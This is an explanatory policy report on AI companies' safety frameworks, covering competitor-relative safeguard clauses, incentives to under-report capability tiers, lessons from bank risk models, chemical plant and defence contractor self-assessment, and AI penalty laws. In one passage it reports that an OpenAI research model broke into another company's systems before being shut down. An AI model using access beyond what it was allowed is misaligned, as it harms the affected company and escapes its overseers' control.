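Several frameworks let a company do less if its competitors do less. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 refer, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds compared with competitors' models.

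| Company | Date introduced | What the framework says |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 for extreme emergencies, broadened in October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones (removed in September 2025, though it may still adjust security to match weaker public models) |
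| Meta | February 2025 | A model's danger depends on whether it would "uniquely enable" a harmful scenario |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to other available tools, including open models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

OpenAI sets the most detailed conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that a change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation.

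Both companies justify the clauses by saying that their safeguards achieve less once a comparable model is available without similar safeguards. None of the frameworks mentions the cost of falling behind, though Williams and colleagues think it may be a concern.

The justification depends on how people choose a model. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse AI, and one company's safeguards stop 99% of attempts while its rival's stop 90%. If everyone uses the weaker model, 100 succeed whatever the first company does, so it can relax its safeguards without adding to the harm. But if half use each model, 55 succeed. If the first company then lowered its figure to 91%, 95 would succeed. It would still be more protective than its rival, as OpenAI's clause requires, but it would fail the condition about overall risk.

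A company would also have to know what its rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. Companies find this hard even with their own models, and outsiders can't see some safeguards. AI Lab Watch adds that a company can't easily prove how good its security is, so each has reason to suspect the others of cutting corners. Williams and colleagues warn that one careless developer could lead many others to relax at once, or that small increases in risk could build up unnoticed. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept lower standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

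There appears to be no public case of a company invoking one of these clauses. Anthropic has since gone further with version 3.0 of its policy, which makes rivals' progress a factor in whether it pauses at all.

After OpenAI again suspended training and testing of its most capable models, its leaders proposed common standards for AI companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company says the suspension put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other developers held themselves to similar standards. Under the proposal, every company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before a model passed an agreed limit.

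The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect some kinds of improvement. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. With a shared limit, a company would lose less by being careful, but each company would still measure its own models.

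### Cautious, or cautious when it is affordable?

These cases could mean that the companies assess their models honestly and err towards caution or, less flatteringly, that they move to a higher tier only once they can afford its safeguards.

| Model | Were the safeguards ready? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard | Higher protections, no known delay |
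| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI had been preparing them since at least June | High in biology, no known delay |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Against misuse, yes; against misalignment, no | High in cybersecurity, no known delay; OpenAI denied that the missing safeguards applied |
| Research model in the Hugging Face incident | No | Shut down, no public tier |
| Astra | No | Possible Critical announced, work paused, release delayed |

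The precautionary decisions on Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex could have come from careful companies or from companies that waited until they could afford the tier's safeguards. A careful company starts work on safeguards early, so it will often have them ready when a model reaches the threshold. If a careful company would be ready 80% of the time and one that waits would be ready 95% of the time, three cases in a row where the safeguards were ready would shift the odds towards waiting by a factor of only about 1.7.

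Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI spoke up before it was ready and lost time as a result. Even allowing for the scrutiny OpenAI was under, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies raise a tier only when doing so does them little harm. The research model supports that idea. The evidence that the model was Critical was at least as public as the evidence about Astra, and the safeguards were missing, yet OpenAI has never said which tier the model belonged in.

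Neither reading explains the changes to the requirements very well. Anthropic narrowed its security standard without denying that Opus 4 might be dangerous, and OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex High while disputing what High required. Someone who checked only the tiers would have found both companies cautious, and would have had to compare successive versions of the frameworks to see where the companies loosened the requirements.

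Dated internal records could do much to distinguish between the two explanations, if they showed when staff first saw results that pointed to a higher tier, when the safeguards passed their tests, and when the company made its decision. If decisions regularly came months after the results but days after the safeguards were ready, affordability would be the better explanation. Caution would be the better explanation if companies often decided before the safeguards were finished and delayed products as a result.

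Records of disagreement would also help, especially any case in which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended a higher tier and the leadership refused. A direct comparison of models placed in different tiers would help as well. OpenAI kept o3 below High in April 2025 and placed ChatGPT agent in High three months later. If the same biology tests, run with equal effort, gave nearly the same scores for both, something other than capability would have to explain the change in tier. The companies could also publish cases in which further study led them to lower a precautionary tier, since a company that really errs towards caution should sometimes find that it was too cautious.

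The public record wouldn't show the most important cases, those in which a company quietly avoided a higher tier. It contains only the tiers that companies chose to announce and the disputes that outsiders were able to start, and almost all of it comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. If a company had five models near a threshold, announced a higher tier for two and quietly found reasons not to move the other three, outsiders would see only two examples of caution. Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to see. The public learned about OpenAI's research model because it broke into another company's systems and that company noticed.

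## What happened in other industries where firms assess their own risk?

Large banks, chemical plants and defence contractors have all reported on their own risk or security under rules that made it expensive to report high risk or weak security. Banks are the most useful comparison because researchers can check a bank's predictions against its later losses. Banks reported less risk when they were short of capital, and they seem to have done so mainly by using the discretion regulators allowed them. There is less evidence on chemical plants and contractors, but it shows that wrong or missing reports can go unnoticed for a long time.

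### How a bank's own estimate sets its capital

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Regulators require a minimum amount, but banks often want to hold less because capital is expensive to raise, particularly for a bank that already has little.

The Basel rules tie the minimum capital a bank must hold to risk. An international committee of regulators agrees on the rules, and each country then adopts them. Under the first version, from 1988, an ordinary company loan required €8 of capital for every €100 lent, however safe the company was. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks themselves estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. A formula turns the estimate into a capital requirement. With standard settings, an estimate of 0.38% requires €5.19 of capital for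 every €100 of unsecured lending, and 0.54% requires €6.09.

A bank's supervisor has to approve each model the bank uses to estimate default risk, and in Germany the bank must first have used the model internally for at least three years. The bank must also check the model every year and adjust it if its estimates don't fit the actual defaults. These controls are stricter than any that apply to capability tiers. But many banks run more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, some of which include judgements such as how well a firm is managed. Loan officers can also overrule the results.

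### The same borrower, with and without a reason to underestimate

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the gradual introduction of these rules in Germany as a natural experiment. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 applied to use their own models. These 45 moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. So for several years, the same bank estimated default risk both for loans where the estimate determined how much capital it had to hold and for loans where it didn't. Two banks might also lend to the same firm under different systems, and both would estimate that firm's default risk.

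For the same firm in the same year, the estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they determined the capital requirement. Correcting the median estimate for this gap would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The banks seem to have known that the loans they reported as safer weren't, since they charged higher interest on them. Those loans lost at least as much money as the others. To get their models approved, the banks also submitted estimates for the loans still under the old system, and those estimates didn't have the same bias.

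The gap was widest for the loans that banks called safest. Behn and colleagues sorted 237,985 loan observations under the new system into four equal groups by the chance of default that the bank had reported:

| Reported chance of default | Actual default rate compared with the reported one | Capital per €100, using the reported rate | Capital per €100, using the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
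| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Sorting loans this way probably exaggerates the error in the first row, because even an unbiased bank underestimates the risk of some loans, and those end up in the safest group. Such a bank also overestimates the risk of others, which should make the estimates in the riskiest group too high, but banks predicted too few defaults there too. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

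The data run to 2012 and include a recession, but that doesn't easily explain why so many more borrowers defaulted than the banks had predicted. The bias appeared in every year, and the loans still under the old system went through the same recession without it. The order in which banks moved their portfolios to the new system doesn't easily explain the bias either. They had to start with their best-performing models, so the first portfolios should have had the most accurate estimates.

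The bias appeared in new loans. For those granted in the year after the reform, banks underestimated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than for those granted in the year before, and defaults in 2010 by about one point more. Banks didn't noticeably cut their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new system, which a supervisor would probably have spotted. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left out unfavourable information that is hard to verify, and they stress that their findings are not about outright fraud. Neither a loan officer who leaves out a doubt about a firm's management nor an AI tester who stops after five attempts has reported anything false.

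### Does under-reporting grow as capital becomes costlier?

The German banks with the least capital, for which additional capital was presumably most expensive, underestimated defaults the most. Better-capitalised banks underestimated them less, and those with capital ratios above 16.7% overestimated them. Banks that depended heavily on lending also gave lower estimates than banks that earned more from other business.

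In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) found a similar pattern in the United States. They studied loans that several banks had made jointly, so the banks were judging the same borrower at the same time. Their data cover 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported chances of default up to one percentage point lower than banks with more capital did. For a typical loan, a gap that large could change the capital requirement by a third.

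Some banks may hold little capital and expect few defaults simply because they are less cautious. To allow for this, Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, and the pattern remained. It was concentrated in loans to private companies, where outsiders have less information to check an estimate against. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on their loans less well, which suggests that these banks set rates using information they had left out of their reports.

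The American study doesn't directly measure whether a bank's estimate is right. It compares each estimate with the median for the same loan, and on average only 2.4 banks reported estimates for a loan. When there are only two, the median is halfway between them, so one bank looks too optimistic and the other too pessimistic even if one of them is right. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that nine large American banks differed widely in their estimates, but only a few were systematically high or low. Much of the disagreement between banks may therefore be honest.

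The two main studies also differ on which loans' risk estimates banks distort most. In Germany it was the safest loans, and in the United States the riskier ones. Both research teams explain their result by the capital formula, under which required capital rises steeply with estimated risk for safe borrowers and levels off for risky ones. Behn and colleagues reason that banks will cut low estimates because a small cut there saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos reason that a bank has to cut a high estimate by more to save the same amount. Because the same formula is used to explain opposite results, these explanations aren't strong evidence of motive. The link with scarce capital is better evidence, since it appears in both countries.

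### Trading losses and a weak penalty

In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) studied banks' estimates of their own trading risk, which can be checked against actual losses every day. Each bank estimates a daily trading loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100. Its capital requirement is this estimate, scaled up to ten days, times a multiplier. The multiplier starts at 3, rises if the bank's losses exceed its estimate on five or more days in a year, and reaches 4 if they do so on ten.

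The main sample covers 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. A bank that estimates its risk accurately should have about 0.63 of these breaches a quarter. The average was close to that, at 0.54, but it was 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. Banks seem to have overstated their risk in calm years and understated it in the financial crisis. That resembles the less flattering reading of the AI companies' record, that they are cautious when caution does little harm to their business.

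The crisis surprised everyone, so Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. A bank that began a quarter with one standard deviation less equity had 1.17 more breaches that quarter. The link was stronger when the financial system was under stress, and after a bank's shares had done badly, which makes new capital harder to raise.

The banks that lost capital in the crisis may also have had the worst models, so Begley and colleagues compared banks just below and just above the five-breach line to separate the effect of incentives from that of bad models. A bank that has just crossed the line already faces closer scrutiny and extra costs, so it has less to lose from another breach. These banks had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below the line. A bank with five breaches may have a slightly worse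 model than one with four, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The penalty was also small. Suppose an honest bank would report $100 million and so need $300 million of capital. If it reports $50 million instead, it needs $150 million, or $200 million with the highest multiplier. The multiplier alone can't deter an understatement that large, so supervisors have to do more. Supervisors may also miss smaller understatements. If breaches are independent and a bank's losses exceed its estimate on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the bank still has about a 44% chance of having fewer than five breaches in a year of 250 trading days.

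Timing strengthens the incentive to underreport risk, because a bank saves capital today, when it may badly need it, and faces the higher multiplier later, when capital may be cheap again. Begley and colleagues point out that Kaplow and Shavell's models of self-reporting don't include this difference. An AI company racing to launch a model is in a similar position.

A bank can also lower its reported risk by choosing among methods that regulators accept. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk varied systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data a bank used. Banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods. An AI company makes similar choices when it decides which version of a model to test and which tools to give it.

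### How bank regulators responded

*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) studied the creation of a central supervisor for European banks, more distant from them than local supervisors were. The central supervisor made banks hold more capital against loans to the same firm than banks under local supervisors did, and it ended the favourable treatment that local supervisors had given large banks. But the banks' risk models also became less informative. A stricter supervisor may therefore get reports that are less biased but also less informative.

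American regulators now want to rely less on banks' own models. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), issued with two other agencies in March, would stop the largest banks from using internal models to calculate how much capital they must hold against loans. According to Covington's *Banking Agencies Propose Wide Ranging Capital Reforms* (2026), the replacement largely standardises the calculation but is more detailed than the existing standard method. Banks could still use their own models for trading risk, with a standard method as a fallback. The agencies describe the change as a way to streamline the rules, so the proposal isn't an official finding that banks cheated.

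*Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025) also recommends simpler rules together with strong capital standards. A simple rule gives a bank less to manipulate, but it also treats some safe loans as risky, which is why regulators first let banks use their own models.

### Chemical plants that reported their own holdings

In 2007, the US Department of Homeland Security began the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them on site. A company whose plant held more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to fill in an online questionnaire. The department used the company's answers to decide whether the plant was high-risk and, if so, to place it in one of four tiers, with stricter security for the higher ones.

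One of those facts was how far a cloud of toxic gas from the plant could travel and still seriously hurt people. In 2015, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked this distance for a sample of plants. It estimated that more than 2,700 of about 6,400 plants with a toxic release risk, or 44%, had reported the wrong distance. The department had been using the figures without verifying them, so some plants may have been put in the wrong tier or wrongly left out of the programme.

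The GAO's estimate includes wrong figures whatever their cause, so it doesn't show how many companies wanted to mislead the government. Many may have misunderstood the instructions, but a mistake that puts a plant in too low a tier is as dangerous to the public as a lie. The department later changed its questionnaire to ask for simpler facts, so that it could calculate the distance itself.

A plant that never reports is harder to find. On 17 April 2013, a fertiliser plant in West, Texas, caught fire and its ammonium nitrate exploded, killing 15 people, most of them emergency responders. The plant had never filled in the department's questionnaire, although it held far more ammonium nitrate than the reporting limit and had told Texas officials that it stored up to 270 tons. The federal programme could have found the plant by comparing its own list with the state's, which officials began to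 do after the explosion.

The programme dealt with terrorism and theft, not fire safety, so a completed questionnaire might not have prevented the disaster. West is also only one case, so we can't infer from it how many other plants had failed to report. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared security rules in seven American settings, including CFATS and the rules for the nuclear and health care industries. They conclude that such rules leave more gaps when any one of four elements is weak: the overseeing institution, the security requirements, the checks or the enforcement. One option they outline for AI starts much as CFATS did, with a developer registering and assessing its model before a tier is assigned. It adds inspections, government attempts to break in, and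 protection for whistleblowers.

### Defence contractors that scored their own security

American defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements. Since late 2020, many have had to give the Pentagon a score for how well they meet them. Scores range from −203, for meeting none of the requirements, to 110, for meeting all of them. Most contractors calculated their own scores.

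In January 2021, MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was really −142. The company didn't correct its report until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025, it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a case started by a whistleblower under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

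The two scores are 246 points apart on a scale that spans 313, a gap too large to be explained by a few debatable answers. MORSECORP may have believed its first score, but after July 2022 it knew of a much worse one and left the old one in place for almost a year. The case shows that a company can score itself very wrongly even on a fairly concrete checklist, but not how common false scores are, because the government publicises the cases it wins.

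The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors were not consistently applying the required cybersecurity protections, and the Pentagon had no practical way to verify most contractors' claims. It therefore created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which began to appear in contracts in November 2025. Contractors with the least sensitive information still assess themselves, many of those with more sensitive information need an outside assessor, and government staff assess those that need the highest level of certification. The Pentagon planned to introduce the main requirement for outside certification in November 2026.

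### How AI differs

| | Banks | Chemical plants | Defence contractors | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure the truth afterwards? | Yes, from defaults and trading losses | Yes, by counting chemicals and repeating calculations | Yes, by inspecting systems | Partly, from later tests, misuse or accidents |
| How many firms? | Dozens in these studies | Tens of thousands reported | Tens of thousands | About a dozen with published frameworks |
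| How fast does the thing measured change? | Over months or years for loans, daily for trading | Usually slowly | When systems or staff change | Every few months, with each new model |
| Does the regulator have its own expertise? | Yes, but the models are complex | Yes, for the basic calculations | Yes, but not enough assessors for every firm | Some, though much of the knowledge is inside the companies |

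Bias in a bank's risk estimates is detectable because the bank makes thousands of them. If it lends to 10,000 firms and gives each a 0.06% chance of default, it expects six defaults. If 53 firms default, its estimates were almost certainly too low. An AI company assesses only a handful of models a year. If it estimates a 10% chance that a model meets a threshold when the evidence supports 30%, later events are unlikely to reveal the error.

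The small number of AI companies is an advantage for a regulator. The Department of Homeland Security couldn't check tens of thousands of questionnaires closely, but a well-staffed agency could examine every leading AI model. However, it would have to work much faster than a bank supervisor. Germany required banks to use a model for three years before relying on it. Claude Opus 5.5 came out about two months after Opus 5, so many generations of AI models would come out during a wait that long.

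Expertise alone may not be enough for a regulator to prevent companies from underestimating risk. German supervisors approved every risk model that banks used, and the banks' estimates were still too low. An AI regulator would have less to check a company's assessment against. The German supervisors could compare a model's estimates with years of loan defaults, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) could repeat a plant's calculation because there was an agreed method. There is no agreed formula for turning an AI model's test scores into a capability tier.

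This also limits how far AI regulators can copy the American banking agencies' move towards standard formulas. A formula for loans can draw on decades of data on defaults. The closest equivalent for AI is training compute, which is a poor guide to what a model can do.

We also can't use the size of the banks' bias (estimates 22% to 29% too low) to predict how likely an AI company is to assign the wrong tier. A bank saves a little capital each time it lowers its estimate slightly, whatever the starting point. An AI company saves nothing by understating the capabilities of a model that is far from a threshold, but when a model is close to one, a small bias can save the company the whole cost of the higher tier. Under-reporting in AI may therefore be rare overall but common for models near a threshold, where it matters most.

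The banks' behaviour does help show which AI companies' assessments to check most closely. The banks' bias grew when capital was scarce, and was concentrated where the rules allowed judgement and outsiders could check least. The equivalent for an AI company is a model near a capability threshold, shortly before an important launch, when the safeguards aren't ready. A regulator with few staff should spend most of its time on such cases.

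The German study's method could also be adapted to test AI companies for bias. Behn and colleagues could detect bias because banks judged the same borrower with and without a reason to give a low estimate of risk. An outside body could remove the names from several models' test results, including those of models already on the market, and ask a company's staff which tier each model belongs in. If the staff regularly chose a higher tier for unnamed results than the company had chosen for its own model on similar evidence, the cost of being in a higher tier would be a likely explanation. The results would need careful interpretation, because staff might recognise their own model or be stricter with one they think belongs to a rival.

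An AI regulator could follow the chemical programme by collecting simple facts and making its own risk assessment. AI companies could hand over complete test records, including the number of attempts and the tools used, rather than only a conclusion. Because of what happened in West, the regulator also has reason to look for models that nobody has reported. Texas officials knew about the ammonium nitrate there, and a chip supplier or cloud provider may similarly know about a large training run before any safety regulator does.

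## Do current legal penalties make honesty pay?

American fines for AI developers are far too small to make honesty the more profitable choice when a high tier is expensive. California's law allows at most $1 million per violation, while a high tier cost $500 million in the earlier illustration. The European Union can fine a large company hundreds of millions, which may be enough. The three American states with such laws punish false statements and broken commitments, and the EU also punishes a failure to test, but none of them punishes a company merely for choosing the wrong tier.

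### What each law punishes

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer can owe a penalty if it:

- fails to publish or send a document that the law requires, such as its framework or the report that accompanies a new model;
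- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident; or
- fails to comply with its own framework.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

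New York's RAISE Act, as amended by a bill in the New York State Senate (2026), has almost the same list. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) does too, and it adds a penalty for skipping a yearly outside audit.

The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods and to assess and reduce those risks. The European Commission can fine a company that breaches these duties intentionally or negligently, refuses access for an evaluation, or answers a request with false or incomplete information. A company can sign the voluntary Code of Practice to help show that it meets the Act's duties, and the Commission takes the Code's commitments into account when setting a fine.

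| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be fined | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) |
| False statement | Yes, unless reasonable and in good faith | Same | Same | Yes, in answer to a Commission request |
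| Breach of own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it also breaches the Act |
| Failure to test | Only if the framework promised the test | Same | Same | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| Wrong tier as such | No | No | No | No, but a poor risk assessment can breach the Act |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
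| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026; a watchdog alleged a breach in February | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties begin in 2028 | Fines possible since August 2026 |

Suppose a California company releases a model in too low a tier. If its staff saw results that met the threshold but the company reported otherwise in the system card, it has made a false statement. If it promised in its framework to hold sessions with outside experts and skipped them, it has breached the framework. But if it promised only "appropriate" testing and staff stopped after five attempts at each task, the attorney general would have trouble identifying a violation.

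California excuses a false statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. So if staff talk themselves into an unreasonable conclusion, their sincerity doesn't protect the company. What counts as reasonable will probably depend on how other developers test, so a company has some protection if the whole industry's tests fail to draw out models' full capabilities.

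There is no good-faith exception for breaching a framework, but a company can write its framework so that putting a model in the wrong tier isn't a breach. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, for example, is met only if Anthropic determines that it is. An outsider who thinks Anthropic got this wrong would have to show that it broke some other promise, perhaps about how it would decide.

The American penalties also don't cover every developer. California forbids every developer with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty section applies only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up that spent billions on training but earned little would owe no penalty under this law for lying about its model.

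### Fines beside the cost of a high tier

A product line with $10 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 53 minutes. A company could owe more than one fine, because a false tier might involve a misleading system card, missing safeguards and several misleading reports to the state. None of the three state laws specifies how to count violations. If prosecutors in each state proved ten violations, the maximum fines would be $10 million in California and $28 million each in New York and Illinois, or $66 million in total.

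Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the bill New York's legislature originally passed could have cost a company $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, but an amendment cut these penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The governor had pressed for the reduction, according to the New York Law Journal (2025), which calls the remaining stakes "modest".

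The table below compares these fines with a tier that costs $500 million. It uses the one-in-three chance of detection from the earlier examples and assumes the company pays the maximum. It also includes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would allow fines of $1 million per violation per day.

| Penalty | Maximum | Expected cost to a company that hides the result | Share of the tier's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
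| California, one violation | $1 million | $0.3 million | 0.07% |
| Ten violations in each of the three states | $66 million | $22 million | 4% |
| New York's original penalties, ten violations | $280 million | $93 million | 19% |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 180 days | $180 million | $60 million | 12% |
| EU, company with $20 billion in turnover | $600 million | $200 million | 40% |
| EU, company with $50 billion in turnover | $1.5 billion | $500 million | 100% |

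The answer changes if the tier costs only $80 million, the lowest earlier estimate for a month's delay. Expected fines in the EU would exceed that, as would those under New York's original penalties, but current expected fines in all three states combined would not.

State fines are large enough to matter for cheaper duties, such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident. These cost a company far less than $1 million in staff time, so even a modest chance of a fine gives it a reason to comply. The fines may also influence whether a company decides that a model belongs in a tier if it has already built that tier's safeguards. They have the least effect when a company has set a launch date for a model near a threshold but has no safeguards ready.

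The EU Act also has the advantage that it requires testing, whatever the tests find, so the regulator can fine a company for failing to test. In the earlier example, a $480 million fine for that failure was enough. The Act's maximum fine of 3% of turnover reaches that amount for any company with more than $16 billion in turnover. But the Commission has to keep a fine proportionate to the offence, so a first offender may pay much less. The Commission would also have to prove that weak testing fell below the state of the art.

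### Federal bills and attempts to override the states

Congress has not replaced the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state AI laws.

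The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can override state AI laws without Congress. Courts have not settled the question. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled.

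Political pressure has been more effective. In February 2026, the White House told a Utah legislative leader that a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

In June, House members circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined audits every six months with civil penalties, both set to expire after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would also have frozen state AI laws for three years, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the freeze.

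In July, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the statutes this clause targets. Overriding those laws would not necessarily reduce developers' penalties. Under the bill, a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, and a company would owe less if it corrected a false tier quickly.

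The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also reach the well-funded start-ups that the state penalties miss. It counts a developer as large if, over three years, the developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The bill would also direct a new Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days.

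Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Defying the order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. The fine alone might not deter a company, since a product line that earns $10 billion a year earns about $27 million a day. But the bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could demand a quick hearing. Anthropic had none of these assurances when it suspended Fable 5, so the bill might make it easier to predict the consequences of an honest admission.

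After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, Trahan proposed on 19 November to let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. If she succeeds, companies could face both state and federal penalties.

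### The White House commitment

In September 2026, the White House and several leading AI companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, each company promised to adopt "robust internal controls" to monitor its models, give an internal team the power to implement those controls, hire an outside auditor to check both, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the work.

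The document sets no fines, but some commentators think the FTC could punish a company that breaks its promises. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and a company that publicly promises an outside audit and never hires an auditor may have deceived its customers. The FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them.

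This argument is stronger when a company has no auditor than when it puts a model in the wrong tier, because the companies promised to have controls, not to reach correct conclusions. A company that put a model in too low a tier could still have kept all four promises, unless it also made a specific false claim about its tests. The Cato Institute asks who would decide whether controls are "robust", and whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action.

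The FTC also has limited power to fine a company for a first deception. It usually obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can then seek penalties if the company disobeys. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated an earlier FTC privacy order. A similar order against an AI company could expose it to large penalties for later false statements about testing, but the company might pay little for the first false tier it reported.

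The Cato Institute worries more that the document puts no limits on the government. Officials might respond to a broken promise with a lawsuit, or with export controls like those that kept Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for about 18 days. A product line that earns $10 billion a year earns about $490 million in that time, far more than any state fine.

A sanction that large could deter dishonesty only if it falls more heavily on companies that hide dangers than on those that report them. Anthropic had publicly announced its models' exceptional abilities before the government acted. If honest and dishonest companies both risk losing $490 million, the threat gives them no reason to be honest.

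### Lawsuits, contracts and executives

A company caught reporting a false tier may lose more in private lawsuits than in fines. The state laws preserve existing legal remedies, so people harmed by a model can still sue for negligence or other wrongs. But the New York and Illinois laws don't create a right for individuals to sue over a violation, and only the attorney general can collect California's penalty.

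Only people who have suffered harm can sue for damages, so a company that puts a model in too low a tier owes nothing in damages if nobody misuses it. After a catastrophe, the company might not be able to compensate the many victims in full.

Investors can sue even if no disaster occurs. Under US securities law, people who buy shares can seek compensation if the company's prospectus misled them about something important and the shares later fell. If investors bought $20 billion of shares in a public offering and lost 10% when a false tier came to light, they would lose $2 billion, more than the maximum EU fine on a company with $50 billion in turnover. They would still have to show that the prospectus itself was misleading and rebut the company's argument that the shares fell for other reasons.

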